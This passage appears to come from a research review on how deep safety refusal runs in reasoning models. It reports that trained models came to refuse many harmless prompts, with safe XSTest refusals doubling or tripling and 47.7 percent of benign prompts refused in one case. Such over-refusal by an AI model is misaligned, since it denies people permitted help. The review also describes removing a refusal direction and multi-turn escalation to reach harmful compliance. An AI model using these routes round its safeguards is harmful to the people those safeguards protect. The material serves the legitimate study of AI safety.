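The measured deviation would drop somewhat even if traces had no effect, because five answers vary less on average than 25. For a prompt that a model refuses half the time, it would drop from about 0.49 to 0.43. The observed drops, from nearly 0.5 to nearly 0, are far larger, so the trace does influence the refusal.

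Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the trace it becomes settled whether the model will comply. They kept the first few sentences of a trace, had the model write the rest ten times, and repeated this with more and more of the trace. In the Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, the outcome was often fixed after a single sentence. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same sentences had much the same effect on the Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually over the whole trace.

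So one model still depends on its opening words, but those of its reasoning trace rather than its answer, while the other seems to depend on a longer stretch of reasoning. The models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. GPT-OSS-20B had SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning about safety policies, whereas DeepSeek documents no safety training for the smaller models. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts per model for this test because the trace decided their outcome, so the results don't describe typical requests.

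Removing a refusal direction raised harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced their performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30 percent. Refusal in these models may be more closely tied to the rest of their processing, which would make it deeper in the internal sense.

For a model that writes a trace $c$ before answering a prompt $x$, the chance of refusal is

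$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of the time after a trace in which it identifies harm and 5 percent of the time otherwise. If training raises the share of traces in which it identifies harm from 40 to 95 percent, refusals rise from 42 to 93 percent, even though the probabilities of the answer's first words, given the trace, stay the same. A KL graph that started at the answer would show no change, while one that started at the trace might show a change spread over many sentences.

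Two recent methods train this earlier decision. *ShallowDefend* has a model assess the user's intent, write a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. Reinforcement learning rewards decisions that match the conversation's known label. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe in every case, even before training. The method still relies on early tokens to control the response, but replaces the stock apology with an explicit judgment. It does not teach the model to refuse at arbitrary points in a reply.

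The table gives results in percent. Safety is the average share of safe responses across five sets of multi-turn conversations, in which a user gradually works towards a harmful request.

| Training added | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: safety / safe XSTest prompts refused | Qwen3 8B: safety / safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 / 10.0 | 46.1 / 7.2 |
| SFT | 75.9 / 14.0 | 59.9 / 17.6 |
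| DPO | 69.4 / 10.4 | 80.2 / 26.0 |
| Decision format, no training | 66.3 / 8.0 | 71.8 / 14.8 |
| Decision format with reinforcement learning | 90.4 / 20.4 | 93.4 / 26.4 |

The trained decision gives the best safety scores here, but it doubled refusals of safe XSTest prompts for Llama and more than tripled them for Qwen3. Those increases are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss of helpfulness as modest. Among the ordinary baselines, SFT helped Llama more and DPO helped Qwen3 more, although both methods used safety data from the same conversations.

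Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reward the model's reasoning as well as its answer. After a short supervised fine-tuning stage, a grader model scores whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content and agree with each other, and whether the answer is useful. The team applied this method to models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, including the full DeepSeek R1.

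On a benchmark that scores answers and reasoning separately, the original R1 gave safe answers 94.6 percent of the time but scored only 38.0 percent for its reasoning. Training raised these figures to 98.8 and 73.0 percent, so a test of answers alone would have missed the larger gain. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version without the reward for safety reasoning, safety on a set of harmful requests fell from 99.6 to 93.7 percent, while the combined score for reasoning and answers fell from 78.0 to 52.1.

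Over-refusal rose here too. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 percent of harmless prompts before training and 47.7 percent after training without harmless look-alikes. Adding look-alikes reduced this to 22.3 percent, and safety fell by only 3 points. As with ordinary SFT, the harmless training examples strongly influenced which prompts the model refused.

Neither set of scores shows that these models can recover once the answer itself has become harmful. A written trace also does not guarantee safety, since the final Olmo 3 Think model has higher unsafe rates.

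### How much applies to standard training

Defenders of the shallow view can reply that most of this evidence comes from special methods or small models. Their claim is about standard SFT and DPO, and a method designed to fix shallow alignment is little evidence that the problem never existed. Decoupled Refusal Training supports their view, since its comparison models were trained on thousands of ordinary refusals and most attacks still succeeded against them.

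The point about special methods is largely right, but the point about size is weaker, because Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 70 billion parameters and Sun and colleagues trained one of 671 billion. The studies of harmfulness signals also used released chat models as their developers had trained them. But those studies measured what a model represents, and their clearest finding is that models often give harmful answers even when a signal of harm is present.

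The reply is weakest for reasoning models, because developers are starting to use special methods routinely to train them. OpenAI used SFT and reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies before it answers. Measurements of the first five tokens of such a model's answer may therefore begin after much of the decision about whether to refuse has been made.
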